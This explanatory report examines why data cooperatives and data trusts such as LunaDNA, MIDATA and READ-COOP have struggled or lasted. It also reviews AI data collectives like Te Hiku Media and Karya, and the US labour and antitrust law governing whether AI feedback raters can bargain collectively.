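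LunaDNA's members owned shares but lacked the control that ownership brings in a cooperative. They could not remove the manager, LunaPBC, for any reason. LunaPBC could rewrite the operating agreement, including the terms of its own fee, without their consent, and the agreement freed it from the duty of loyalty that a manager would normally owe. LunaPBC could not take away members' right to withdraw their data, but members who did so received nothing for their shares. LunaDNA's members therefore had less protection than the beneficiaries of a trust.

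LunaDNA's accounts help explain why it closed. In the first half of 2021, it took in $39,021 and had expenses of $95,977, so revenue covered about 41% of them. These expenses included storing the database and reporting to the regulator, but not the pay of LunaPBC's 13 full-time employees. If each employee cost $100,000 a year, their pay would have added $650,000 over the six months, nearly 17 times the revenue.

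Members would have earned little even if LunaDNA had cost nothing to run. LunaPBC was entitled to half of net revenue from commercial customers and everything that non-profit customers paid. If all $39,021 of revenue had come from commercial customers, the members' half would have been worth about 2.4 cents for each share they had earned by November 2021, or about $7 for someone who had contributed a whole genome.

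Drug companies were interested in this kind of data. LunaPBC announced a programme with Takeda in December 2021 to study Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, and one with Biogen two months later. The agreements were with LunaPBC rather than LunaDNA, so LunaDNA's revenue may understate what companies would pay to reach its members.

LunaDNA closed on 31 January 2024. In its farewell message, quoted in RARE Daily's *LunaDNA Shutting Down* (2024), the company said it was proud to have shown the value of treating patients as partners. RARE Daily adds that LunaDNA had reported having no cash or liquid assets in June 2022. LunaDNA never planned to raise money itself and relied on LunaPBC to pay its bills, so the lack of cash alone did not indicate a sudden crisis. The most likely explanation for the closure is that LunaPBC could no longer find investors to cover the losses.

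### Data trusts that stayed on paper

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, ran three pilots with the UK government between January and March 2019. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that advised on two of them, describes what each one examined:

- With the conservation network WILDLABS, the ODI asked whether a trust could make video and sound recordings of wildlife easier to share, with the long-term aim of reducing illegal trade.
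- With the charity WRAP, it looked at whether a trust could help reduce food waste.
- With the Royal Borough of Greenwich and the Greater London Authority, it considered data on energy use, parking spaces and charging bays for electric vehicles.

The pilots tested designs, and none ended with trustees managing data. Jeni Tennison, chief executive of the Open Data Institute (ODI), called for funding to take pilots such as the wildlife one into a next phase. The ODI also commissioned advice on how trustees should make decisions. The ODI's *Designing decision making processes for data trusts* suggests that trusts may be most valuable when data has many providers and possible uses, and people disagree about how to use it. That describes a large group of raters better than it does the Greenwich pilot, where public bodies were mainly deciding how to share information about local services.

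The ODI concluded that UK trust law was "inappropriate" for data trusts. Its legal advisers argued mainly that data cannot be the property of a trust. Ben McFarlane, a law professor at Oxford, replied later in 2019 that a trust could hold people's rights over data instead. The disagreement remains largely theoretical because hardly anyone has tried to set up such a trust.

In 2019, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a "civic data trust" to govern data from sensors and cameras in a planned Toronto neighbourhood. The company abandoned the whole development in 2020, citing economic uncertainty, though the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) thinks local opposition probably mattered more.

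GPAI's study includes a 2021 survey by the ODI and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation. Of the 45 respondents, 22 were building or running data projects and 23 were experts on the subject. Seven of the 22 practitioners reported that their project performed all six functions of a data trust, which include pooling data, negotiating its use and binding trustees to act in members' interests.

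The researchers could not confirm that any of the seven was a data trust. One gave no name, two had not started operating, two made technology for other people's trusts, and one preferred not to call itself a data trust. The seventh was Worker Info Exchange, which helps gig workers obtain and understand the data companies hold about them. The researchers could not tell whether it had any trustees, and the organisation agreed that it did not meet the definition.

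The ODI's pilots and GPAI's survey therefore included no confirmed working trusts in the legal sense. The GPAI project had a sympathetic co-lead in Neil Lawrence, who had proposed bottom-up data trusts with Sylvie Delacroix. But some of the experts were losing patience, and said the idea had become "somewhat of a fantasy".

The practitioners had mostly chosen other forms, such as limited companies, foundations and non-profits, so the result doesn't prove that trusts fail. Only one mentioned considering trust law, and that project had got no further than research. Appointing expert trustees was the function they reported least often. A project can build a data-pooling platform with a grant and some programmers, but it also has to find people willing to accept legal responsibility for other people's data. That may be even harder outside England. The use of trusts is less settled in Kenya and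 South Africa, according to GPAI's legal review, and vendors recruit many raters in Kenya.

The Data Trusts Initiative later funded research and further pilots with a donation from the Patrick J McGovern Foundation, according to ML@CL, a machine learning group at Cambridge. The pilots explored trusts for family doctors' patient records, for data about children born in Scotland and for the residents of Brixham, a fishing town in Devon. It is unclear whether any of them later managed data under a trust deed.

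### Why projects closed or stayed small

Petreski, Marjanovic and Cheong (2025), in *What makes and breaks Data Cooperatives*, compared six data cooperatives and identified four factors that may decide whether one lasts: funding, the setting it operates in, what members gain from it, and how much it depends on large companies' platforms and technology.

The setting may have helped MIDATA, because its founders did not have to explain cooperatives to the Swiss, whose supermarket chain Migros is a cooperative with more than two million members. But six cases are too few to rank the four factors. Even if each factor could only be favourable or unfavourable, there would be 16 combinations, and six cooperatives could cover at most six.

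People who study or run data cooperatives also offer more specific explanations for their difficulties. Each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| No paying buyer | Accounts in which sales stay below running costs |
| Grant dependence | A closure soon after outside money ran out |
| Too few members | Buyers who decline because the pool is too small |
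| Free-riding | People who want the results but knowingly leave the data or fees to others |
| Passive voters | Low turnout, uncontested elections and leaders whom nobody questions |
| Blocked access to data | A platform that cuts off the supply, followed by a loss of members or buyers |

LunaDNA gives the best support for the first explanation, because it had to publish accounts. Its revenue grew from $11,813 in 2020 to more than three times that in the next six months. Buyers were arriving, but too slowly for a company that had to pay 13 people at its manager's offices.

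Most practitioners in GPAI's survey relied on donations, public money or private investment, and only a quarter described any earned income. However, 80% of their projects were less than five years old or had not started, and most young organisations rely on outside funding. Showing that this dependence causes closures would require comparing projects that lost a grant with similar ones that kept it. LunaDNA is the closest case, though its funders were investors rather than grant-makers. Driver's Seat reported trouble finding funding, but that could have caused its decline or resulted from poor sales.

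Half of the practitioners' projects had 1,000 members or fewer. How many members a buyer needs depends on what it wants to learn. According to LunaDNA's filing, many genetic studies need data from tens of thousands of people. Its members had earned shares equivalent to about 16,500 basic DNA tests. That pool was probably too small to attract a large drug company studying a common disease. But data from a few hundred patients can be valuable for research on a rare disease, which may be why Takeda and Biogen were interested.

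Small size also perpetuates itself. Buyers wait for a bigger pool, and without buyers there is little to offer new members.

None of the cases demonstrates free-riding, although health research makes it easy because a new treatment helps patients whether or not they gave data. The 8,100 people who registered for the pollen app still offered their data, as did many users of Open Humans, an American non-profit through which people donate personal data to research projects. Open Humans had 12,364 members in September 2021. Low membership could be a sign of free-riding, but it could just as easily mean that most people have never heard of the project. A survey could distinguish between these explanations by asking non-members whether they knew about the project and why they didn't join.

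The evidence on voting is even thinner. Accounts of MIDATA and Driver's Seat describe what members may vote on, but don't give turnout figures. Passive voters cannot have been the problem at LunaDNA, because members had no say in how the company was run. At Open Humans, members approve each use of their own data, and anyone in the community can join a public review of proposed projects. This takes more effort than an annual meeting, but each decision concerns something people have a reason to care about.

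Driver's Seat may have had its access to data blocked, though there is no sign that a platform deliberately cut it off. A clearer example of dependence on other companies is openSNP, a free public collection of genetic data launched in 2011, though it was not a cooperative. Most of its users uploaded results from testing companies such as 23andMe. When its co-founder announced the closure, he cited 23andMe's bankruptcy and the growing risks of publishing genetic data, according to CyberInsider's *OpenSNP to shut down and delete all user submitted DNA data*.

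Data projects without individual members also have trouble lasting. In *Designing data collaboratives' governance dimensions for long-term stability*, Bartolomucci and Bartalucci (2024) studied 16 partnerships in which organisations such as companies and public bodies share data for a social purpose, and noted that such partnerships often fail to get beyond the pilot stage. Low turnout among members cannot explain these failures, so at least some of the difficulty in sustaining data projects must have another cause, most likely paying for the work once the pilot money ends.

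### The projects nobody wrote about

Researchers mostly study projects they have heard of. The GPAI team sent its survey to about 100 people and also spread it through social media, newsletters and respondents' own contacts. Nearly three-quarters of those who answered worked in Europe. The team chose Driver's Seat, Open Humans and MIDATA as case studies, partly because they were already operating. It called them perhaps some of the most promising examples anywhere, but less than three years later Driver's Seat was in a phase of reflection.

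This kind of selection can make the survival rate look higher than it is. Suppose 40 data cooperatives start and 25 of them fold before anyone writes about them. If nine of the other 15 survive, a researcher who studies only those 15 will find a survival rate of 60%, when the true rate is 22.5%.

Some of the evidence also comes from people who promote data cooperatives. In *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025), founders and executives wrote the case studies of their own organisations. For the same project, two American non-profits, the Project Liberty Institute and the Decentralization Research Center, interviewed 16 experts in late 2024. *From Theory to Action* (Nicole, 2025) reports that the experts agreed data cooperatives had "immense promise" but remained rare and often small. People who work in the field can be expected to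 praise it, so their admission that there are few examples is more informative.

Publicity can also make the field look weaker than it is, because journalists and foundations tend to notice new organisations with ambitious aims, which may be the most likely to fail. Nicole and colleagues include older farming and finance cooperatives that are adding data services to an existing business. These cooperatives already have members, staff and income, so they can survive a data project that earns nothing for several years. A raters' collective might improve its chances in the same way by starting inside an established union or professional association.

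### What would be different for feedback

MIDATA, Salus and LunaDNA had to gather records before they had much to offer a buyer. Feedback can be produced to order, so a collective could agree a contract before collecting any data. It would also need fewer members. A pool of 1,000 is small for genetics but enough for the 60,000 comparisons in the earlier example.

Members of a rater cooperative would have a much stronger financial reason to take part than LunaDNA's members had. LunaDNA offered $21 in shares for a whole genome, and a rater who keeps $37.50 an hour earns that much cash in 34 minutes.

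Running costs look manageable if there is enough work. LunaDNA's recorded expenses and the assumed staff costs come to about $746,000 for six months. A collective of 1,000 raters with the same costs could cover them by deducting $5 from each hour's pay if members averaged about 149 hours over that period, or just under six hours a week. A smaller staff would reduce the hours needed, but a collective without a contract would have no pay to deduct from.

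The collective would still need outside money at the beginning. Suppose it wins a six-week contract worth $500,000 and pays two-thirds of that to members in equal weekly amounts, while the developer pays for each batch four weeks after delivery. By the time the first payment arrives, the collective will already have paid members about $222,000. A loan could cover this, since the collective could show the lender a signed contract, which grant-funded data projects have seldom had.

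In other respects, feedback is a harder business than health data. Ten research teams can use the same genome, and it will still be useful in five years, whereas comparisons suit one buyer and are soon out of date. MIDATA can survive a year with little demand because its account holders lose nothing by leaving their records where they are. Raters who go six months without work will find it elsewhere, probably with a vendor, leaving the collective with nothing to sell.

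## Collectives that already supply data for AI

READ-COOP in Austria, Mozilla Data Collective in Britain, Te Hiku Media in New Zealand and Karya in India collect data for AI from many people and offer those people more control or money than an ordinary vendor does. The four organizations describe themselves in similar language, but only READ-COOP is a cooperative.

| Organisation | Legal form | What people supply | Who controls the organisation | Where money goes |
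|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ-COOP | European cooperative | Corrected transcriptions of old documents | Members, by vote | Back into the cooperative |
| Mozilla Data Collective | Social enterprise | Finished datasets, many of them in less common languages | Its board | Licence fees go to whoever uploaded the data |
| Te Hiku Media | Charity | Recordings of Māori speech | Five Māori tribes, jointly | Grants help pay for language tools |
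| Karya | Non-profit | Speech and text in Indian languages | Its management | Wages, plus royalties when data sells again |

### A cooperative that learns from corrections

READ-COOP runs Transkribus, software that transcribes old handwriting. A historian uploads photographs of a parish register, the model transcribes them, and she corrects its mistakes. Her corrections can train a model for that handwriting. With users' consent, READ-COOP also uses corrections to improve the models it offers to everyone. Corrections of a model's output are a form of human feedback, so this is the closest existing case to a feedback cooperative. Preference data would be harder to handle because it lacks the single correct answer that a page of handwriting normally has.

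In *The artificial intelligence cooperative*, Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025) trace READ-COOP to two research projects that received €10.6 million from the European Commission between 2013 and 2019. Most of them sat on the cooperative's board, so this is an insiders' account. When the grants ended, Transkribus had more than 20,000 registered users. Its developers estimated that recreating its collection of corrected text would cost at least €2–3 million.

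READ-COOP trains its own models, charges people to use them, and takes on large transcription contracts for archives, rather than relying on selling this text to AI developers. Many of its suppliers are therefore also its customers. Members including Amsterdam's city archive and the Dutch National Archives supplied 18 million words for a model of Dutch handwriting, which gets about 4.9% of characters wrong. An archive with a backlog of Dutch records gains from a better model even if nobody pays it for the words.

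In October 2024, the cooperative had 227 members and Transkribus had 235,000 user accounts, or about one member for every 1,000 accounts. One institutional member can cover several users, but most people whose corrections might improve the models have no vote. Use has also grown faster than membership. Transkribus (2025) reported that it had processed 150 million images by November 2025, up from 90 million in October 2024, while membership had reached 255 by the 2025 general meeting.

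### What a vote costs and who uses it

Under its statutes, READ-COOP issues shares only for cash, so nobody can earn a share by correcting pages. READ-COOP's *Become a member & co-owner of Transkribus* lists the price as €250 a share. An individual buys one share and has one vote. An institution gets one vote for every four shares, up to five votes, so the largest institutions have five times an individual's votes for 20 times the price. This departs from one member, one vote, but the cap stops a rich university from buying control.

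Members elect the board and vote on the statutes and other major decisions. Their attendance is recorded, whereas the accounts of MIDATA and Driver's Seat included no turnout figures. In 2020, 34 of the 55 members (62%) attended the general meeting in person or by proxy. In 2025, 75 of 255 (29%) did. Those 75 held 41% of the votes, which suggests that institutions with several votes were more likely to attend than individuals.

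Terras and colleagues call this engagement exceptional, citing research in which at least 95% of cooperative members took no part in governance. The comparison is fair, but the falling share of members who attend should worry the founders of a larger collective. Membership grew almost fivefold in five years, while attendance little more than doubled.

Members receive no profits because READ-COOP commits, in *A cooperative to unlock our written past*, to reinvesting every surplus. They get 10% off their purchases, but an individual member would have to spend €625 a year to recover the €62.50 annual fee. Paying people according to what they contribute would be difficult because READ-COOP trains its models so that inputs can't be traced to particular documents. It names contributors only when they agree, as with the Dutch model.

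Thibault Clérice, who reviewed the first version of the study for the journal, asked whether people who join for a discount differ from ordinary subscribers. The study's survey doesn't settle this. Seven of its 34 respondents gave the discount as a reason for joining, and seven wanted to support the service's development. Over half had joined in the cooperative's first 18 months, so newer members had little influence on the results.

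Clérice also argued that Transkribus might owe its success to being first, and to models that users cannot take elsewhere. He compared its sale of models trained on users' data to OpenAI's practice, since neither organization publishes its data or models. READ-COOP's members can vote on how the business operates, and no outside investor takes the profit. The comparison is harder to rebut for the many users who aren't members and so have no vote. The revised study acknowledges the advantage of being first and says that READ-COOP may be an outlier.

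General-purpose models now threaten that advantage. Co-director Florian Stauder said in an interview in *Bringing AI back to the community* (Park, 2026) that models such as ChatGPT were getting better at reading historical documents. READ-COOP plans to connect these models to Transkribus instead of building its own large ones. Users will have to opt in, because commercial developers don't offer the same guarantees about data. According to Transkribus, the cooperative's directors put the competition on the agenda for the opening session of their September 2026 conference. A feedback cooperative that trained its own reward model would face the same competition, probably sooner.

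### A marketplace with a collective's name

Mozilla Data Collective launched in November 2025 as a place where organisations can offer datasets to AI developers. The Mozilla Foundation reported that by May 2026 more than 190 organisations were sharing over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages. The datasets include oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon, and Romansh newspapers from Switzerland. Users include journalists, public laboratories and technology companies, though the foundation does not name any large AI developer.

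Organisations that share data through Mozilla Data Collective can give it away, limit it to research or education, set a price, or approve each buyer before the download. According to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025), the data's owner keeps the whole fee and the buyer pays the collective another 5% on top. A feedback vendor such as Mercor keeps about a third of its revenue, but it also has to find and supervise the people who do the work.

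A 5% fee will take a long time to support the company unless sales are large. The Mozilla Foundation has committed up to $10 million, and buyers would have to spend $200 million on licences before the fee raised that much. The payment system had not yet launched in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026). According to a catalogue entry from that spring, *Mozilla Data Collective* (2026), there were no stable public figures on transactions. The number of datasets is therefore a poor guide to how much contributors will earn.

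SiliconANGLE also reports that the fee structure is meant to encourage collective bargaining. But when every uploader sets its own price, organisations with similar recordings compete. Mozilla Data Collective's board includes a former director of the Mozilla Foundation, and the company's launch publicity does not mention a vote for uploaders.

The platform promises 100% of the fee to the uploader, who may not be the person whose speech or writing is in the dataset. A community archive might share the money with its speakers or spend it on its own upkeep. Pangeanic, a commercial data vendor, also supplies datasets through the platform, and its contributors' share depends on their contracts with the company.

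The company grew out of Common Voice, for which more than half a million volunteers have recorded speech. Some of their communities later asked who profited when AI companies used the open recordings, while others still wanted to give their data away. People may change their terms once they see what buyers do with their work, which is a reason to avoid permanent licences.

### Guardians of Māori speech

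Te Hiku Media began as a radio station in the far north of New Zealand. It belongs collectively to five iwi, or Māori tribes, according to a 2024 media release from RNZ, the national public broadcaster. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive (*Teaching the machines to speak*, Indigenous Business Review), so Te Hiku wanted a computer to do it.

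The archive was not enough, because a speech model also needs recordings matched to text. The Spinoff reports that Te Hiku launched a competition in 2018 for people to record themselves. About 2,500 people produced some 310 hours of speech in ten days, according to Hao's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). Cleary's *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (2024) puts the resulting system's accuracy at 92%.

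Te Hiku Media controls the data through licences based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. Under its *Kaitiakitanga License* for Rongo, a pronunciation app, recordings stay on the user's phone unless the user shares them. If the user shares them, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of the recordings and of the scores its model gave them. Users of Kaituhi, a transcription tool, remain the guardians of the audio they upload. According to Kukutai (2024), the licence for the underlying software forbids using it for surveillance or to build collections of Māori text and speech.

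Like a trustee, a guardian holds data for other people's benefit and owes them care. It is unclear whether a speaker could sue Te Hiku as a beneficiary could sue a trustee. Speakers influence Te Hiku mainly through their tribes, so a person who belongs to none of the five has less influence. The tribes existed long before the data, so Te Hiku never had to build a membership from scratch.

Public money pays for much of the work. Te Hiku won government data science funding in 2019, and MBIE, New Zealand's business ministry, has funded a project to analyse Māori and English texts for climate planning. Some of the recordings Te Hiku uses come with a ban on financial gain. Speakers receive tools in their own language rather than royalties.

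The licences restrict only people who need Te Hiku's permission. Coffey reported in *Māori are trying to save their language from Big Tech* (2021) that Te Hiku had refused to supply an American data vendor. A year later, OpenAI's researchers listed 1,381 hours of audio classed as Māori among the web recordings they had used to train Whisper, a speech model. Some of it may have been mislabelled, but the total is more than four times what Te Hiku's competition collected. A feedback collective is better protected against such copying because new judgements of a developer's unreleased model are not available on the web.

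### Royalties without ownership

Karya, founded in Bengaluru in 2021, is the closest of the four to a feedback vendor. It recruits mainly poor, rural Indians to record, transcribe and label their languages on a phone, and it has sold data to Microsoft. Perrigo's *The Workers Behind AI Rarely See Its Rewards*, a 2023 feature in *Time*, put its minimum pay at $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. About 30,000 people had worked for it by then. If Karya resells the data, the workers who made it receive the proceeds.

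Karya pays royalties of the kind discussed earlier. Royalties suit speech data because several companies can train on the same hour of spoken Marathi, but a similar organization that collected preference data would have little to resell.

The workers do not own Karya or elect the people who run it. Karya aims to spread work among as many poor households as possible, so workers move on once they have earned about $1,500, roughly a year's average income in India. That takes 300 hours at $5 an hour. The rule makes sense for a charity, but members of a cooperative would be unlikely to vote for it, and a buyer of difficult feedback would want experienced workers to stay.

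At least one large technology company has bought from Karya, an organisation with social aims that could recruit thousands of people and deliver a finished product. This also weakens one explanation for the lack of feedback cooperatives, which is that large technology companies won't buy from suppliers with social aims.

### Volunteers who gave feedback to everyone

Before vendors dominated the market, some researchers hoped that volunteers would build a public stock of human feedback. The largest attempt was OpenAssistant, organised by the German non-profit LAION. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf et al., 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote 161,443 messages, playing both the user and the chatbot, and gave 461,292 quality ratings. They also ranked alternative replies, which produced preference data.

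Volunteers contributed about 12 messages each on average, but participation was very uneven. Köpf and colleagues warned that the data overrepresented the values and interests of the most active volunteers. In a survey of contributors, 89% were men and the median age was 26. Nobody had chosen the volunteers to represent future users, and no contract obliged them to continue. LAION declared the project complete in October 2023, less than a year after data collection began.

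Other projects collected conversations that people were already having. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports that the browser plugin ShareGPT gathered more than 400,000 ChatGPT conversations and published 90,000 of them before its data service shut down. A similar platform, Collective Cognition, also stopped.

The ShareLM plugin records a user's chats with several models and lets the user rate them with a thumbs up or down. It waits 24 hours before uploading anything, so users can delete what they want to keep private. Deleting a chat after publication has little effect because somebody has probably downloaded a copy.

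The ShareLM collection contained more than 2.3 million conversations in 2024, but these came largely from existing datasets, one of which had over a million. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledged that the plugin still had few users. In their test with ten people, installation went smoothly, but only half used the window for rating or deleting conversations.

Chatbot Arena made a more durable exchange with its volunteers, letting them use many chatbots for free and asking them to vote between two anonymous answers. Developers cared about the resulting rankings, and in May 2025 the company that Arena's creators had formed raised $100 million from investors. Voting gave the volunteers no part in running the company. Volunteer feedback can evidently become valuable enough to support a business, which is an argument for settling who owns the project before that happens.

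### No known sale to a large developer

There seems to be no public record of a cooperative or trade union selling preference data to a large AI developer. This is some evidence that none has, but a small cooperative could be working for a vendor under a confidentiality agreement. Terras and colleagues spent a year looking for cooperatives that develop and host AI for others to use and found only READ-COOP, but they were not looking for sellers of ratings. *Co-ops and their allies gather in Bangkok to shape AI* (Co-operative News, November 2026) still described the movement's task as turning "scattered experiments" into an economy.

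**Start-up capital** is probably the largest obstacle. Terras and colleagues call it a central reason AI cooperatives are rare, and READ-COOP's structure shows why investors stay away. A member who leaves gets back the €250 paid for each share, however much the cooperative has grown, so nobody can profit by buying shares early and selling them later. READ-COOP needed only €30,000 in capital to register, but it inherited a product developed with €10.6 million in public grants. Mercor announced $750 million of new investment in November 2026.

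Terras and colleagues also cite five-year survival rates of about 80% for cooperatives and 44% for companies generally. The difference could mean that cooperatives are hard to start but fairly likely to last once they do, or that only groups with unusually good prospects manage to register one.

Democratic organisations also take time to build. READ-COOP's founder was discussing a cooperative for a related purpose in 2012–13, put the idea into a grant application in 2015, and held the founding ceremony in 2019. A feedback contract may last six weeks, so raters who start organising when a developer announces a project will be too late. They need an organisation that already exists and can survive between contracts.

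READ-COOP's 255 members could not replace Mercor's workforce, but a small collective of specialists, such as the Finnish tax lawyers in the earlier example, would not need to replace that workforce to supply feedback in its own field.

Developers' secrecy would remain a problem even for a well-funded group. READ-COOP discusses prices and planned features with its members in monthly meetings and a busy online chat, and a developer that hides its name from raters would be unlikely to accept such openness.

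### What has lasted

READ-COOP and Te Hiku have lasted longest, and both started with material that was hard to find elsewhere. A rival could hire people to read Dutch court records or speak Māori, but it would first need access to the archives and the trust of those who hold them. Mozilla Data Collective is also trying to offer material that is hard to find elsewhere, though it is only a year old.

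Their contributors also use what they help to build. Archivists correct transcriptions because they need to search their own records, and Māori speakers gain software that works in their language. The product is useful even if no AI company wants the data, so these collectives depend less on a single large buyer than paid raters do, who need a buyer from the start.

Shared purpose also makes decisions easier. Terras and colleagues cite research showing that cooperatives tend to succeed when their members have similar interests. READ-COOP's members all want accurate transcription, although one survey respondent asked whether the cooperative put national archives ahead of small museums. Raters who disagree about what a chatbot should say would have more disputes to settle.

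Both organisations had years of public funding, so their survival is weak evidence that a collective could support itself financially from the start. The most promising groups to copy them would be those that need a specialised model themselves, such as medical translators or Welsh-speaking nurses. They could correct the model's output as part of their ordinary work, use the improved model, and sell access to hospitals. Their own profession would be their first customer, and a large developer could become a customer later.

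## The right to bargain and the record of data workers' organisations

A group of medical translators that agrees on a minimum price for correcting a developer's model might be a union or an illegal cartel, depending on whether the translators are employees, what they sell and where they work.

### Employees and freelancers in American law

Most employees of private companies in the United States can organise under the National Labor Relations Act. If 30% of a group ask for an election and most of those who vote choose a union, the employer has to bargain with the union in good faith but doesn't have to agree to anything. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, runs the elections and hears complaints.

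Congress excluded independent contractors from the National Labor Relations Act in 1947. The Act therefore doesn't require vendors to bargain with a union of freelance raters, or stop them from dropping raters who join. Some raters have sued vendors, including Surge AI and Scale AI, arguing that they are employees rather than contractors.

Freelancers who agree on a price also risk breaking the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits price-fixing, because the law usually treats each of them as a separate business. Suppose 1,000 freelance raters agree to charge a developer $42.50 an hour instead of $20, and each works 200 hours. The developer would pay an extra $4.5 million. If a court found the agreement illegal, the developer could claim three times that, or $13.5 million, and could try to collect all of it from any one of the raters. That risk may deter a cautious group from starting, though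 few companies would want to be seen ruining a rater financially.

Employers once used the Sherman Act against unions, which were the defendants in 12 of the first 13 successful cases under it. Congress responded with a labour exemption. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour is not a commodity, and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 protects "labor disputes" even when the two sides are not employer and employee.

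The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) concluded in January 2025 that this exemption can cover freelancers. Under the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity by Workers*, the main test is whether the dispute concerns either pay for people's labour or their working conditions. The FTC relied on a 2022 appeal court ruling about 37 jockeys in Puerto Rico who refused to race because they wanted more money and safer conditions. The court held that the exemption protected them even if they were independent contractors.

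Raters who sell their time resemble the jockeys, but the exemption doesn't cover people who sell goods. In *Columbia River Packers v. Hinton* (1942), fishermen lost because their dispute was about the price of fish. The FTC also excludes sales of finished products, and says that highly paid professionals with their own businesses would often fall outside the exemption.

These limits matter when choosing a legal form. A union that negotiates an hourly rate for comparisons is bargaining over labour, while a cooperative that licenses finished rubrics or charges for scores from its own reward model is selling a product. A lawyer who writes rubrics for $400 an hour alongside her own practice may count as a business whichever organisation she joins.

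Opponents think the FTC went too far even for people who sell only their time. The Federalist Society's *Parting Shots* cites *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), in which the Supreme Court condemned a boycott by lawyers who defended poor people in Washington and wanted higher fees from the city. Much like raters, the lawyers sold hours of work to a single large buyer. The Court's opinion dealt mainly with free speech, so it is weaker evidence about the labour exemption than the Federalist Society suggests. Still, JD Supra's *FTC Commissioner Endorses Exempting Organizing Gig Workers From Antitrust Liability* describes the jockeys' ruling as a minority view in the courts.

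The FTC's commissioners adopted the statement 3–2. Andrew Ferguson, who became chair days later, objected in his *Dissenting Statement* (2025) that the outgoing administration should not announce new policies. He did not address the substance, according to McDermott's *Unpacking Biden's Last-Minute Antitrust Worker Protections*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the FTC's statement as adopted and shows no withdrawal. But the FTC warned that the statement doesn't bind other agencies or private plaintiffs, so a developer could still sue.

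The Insights Association, which represents American market researchers, headlined its response to the statement *FTC Promotes Unionization of Research Subjects*. Paid survey participants do much the same thing as raters who compare chatbot answers, though usually for minutes rather than months.

### A safe harbour for joint sellers

American law doesn't automatically forbid a cooperative from selling a joint product. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), thousands of composers had licensed all their songs together for one fee. The Supreme Court declined to treat this as automatically illegal, because no composer could offer the package alone, and sent the case back for judges to weigh the licence's benefits against its harm. A cooperative could make the same argument about a balanced set of 60,000 comparisons from 1,000 people, which no single rater could supply. A group that only fixed its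 members' hourly price could not use this argument, and even a cooperative with a joint product would need money for lawyers to make it.

Vincent and colleagues want competition authorities to remove this uncertainty with a "safe harbor", meaning published guidance or rules stating that joint bargaining ventures by producers of information do not violate antitrust law. They think legal obstacles may be the most basic, since producers who fear a lawsuit may never organise. American farmers have had a similar protection since the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which lets them market their crops together. The agriculture secretary can intervene if they raise prices too far.

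The FTC's statement on labour covers less than this proposal because it leaves out finished products, and most of the producers Vincent and colleagues write about sell those. Guidance also wouldn't stop developers from suing, but a law like the one for farmers would.

Vincent and colleagues also mention state law. Under *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a state may replace competition with its own regulation if it has a clear policy and, as later cases added, supervises the results. Seattle tried to let ride-hailing drivers bargain together, but a federal appeal court held in 2018 that the city lacked this protection from antitrust law because the state of Washington had neither authorised nor supervised the price-setting. Massachusetts in 2024 and California in 2025 passed laws that give such drivers a route to collective bargaining. State laws may be harder to apply to raters, because those on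 a single project may live in thirty states, whereas most drivers' trips stay within one.

### Whether the developer has to negotiate

Raters employed by a vendor can form a union, but the vendor may have little to offer them if the developer sets the budget and the deadlines. American law addresses this by treating a company as a joint employer, with a shared duty to bargain, if it controls another firm's workers closely enough. The test requires "substantial direct and immediate" control, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule* (2026). A court struck down a broader 2023 rule before it took effect. The Service Employees International Union is challenging the narrower rule, as James and Blakely (2026) report in *NLRB Withdraws 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard in "Ministerial" Action*.

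Workers have met the narrow test twice in cases against Google. In April 2023 a team in Austin, Texas, that worked on YouTube Music for the vendor Cognizant voted 41–0 to join the Alphabet Workers Union. Google denied being their employer and refused to bargain, and the NLRB ruled in January 2024 that the refusal was illegal, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Must Bargain With YouTube Worker Union, US Labor Board Rules* (2024).

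About a month after the workers' victory, in February 2024, Google's contract with Cognizant expired and they lost their jobs. Labor Relations Update's *D.C. Circuit Erases NLRB Joint Employer Order After Google Cognizant Contract Lapses* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court then treated the dispute as moot because there was no longer anyone to bargain for. The court also set aside the finding that Google was a joint employer, which the union had hoped to use in other complaints.

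The other group worked for the vendor Accenture, writing Google's help pages, and had helped train Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Roth (2023) reported in The Verge that they began organising in June 2023, after Bard became part of their work. They voted 26–2 for the union that autumn. In November 2024 the NLRB confirmed, by two votes to one, that Google was their joint employer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Jointly Employs Contract Workers, US Labor Board Rules* (2024).

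In April 2026 the NLRB ordered Google to bargain with the workers, in *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC, as joint employers* (2026). Google said it did not object to the workers forming a union but was not their employer (Smith, *Google Will Appeal NLRB’s Joint Employer Ruling*, 2026). Both sides went to court, and a random draw sent the case to the Ninth Circuit, an appeals court that has largely sided with the NLRB (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s Challenge to Joint Employer Ruling Heads to Ninth Cir*, 2026).

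Google argued that since July 2024 it no longer set minimum standards for Accenture workers' wages and benefits. Setting those standards had been an important reason for calling it a joint employer. In its written decision, the NLRB dismissed the argument because Google had raised it too late. The argument might succeed in a new case, so a developer could reduce its duty to bargain by withdrawing protections from its vendors' staff.

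Delaying bargaining also costs an employer little. The union first asked Google to bargain on 11 December 2023, and the NLRB's order came nearly 28 months later. The board's majority refused to make Google compensate the workers for that time, though one member, David Prouty, would have done so. Most feedback projects would end long before such a case was resolved.

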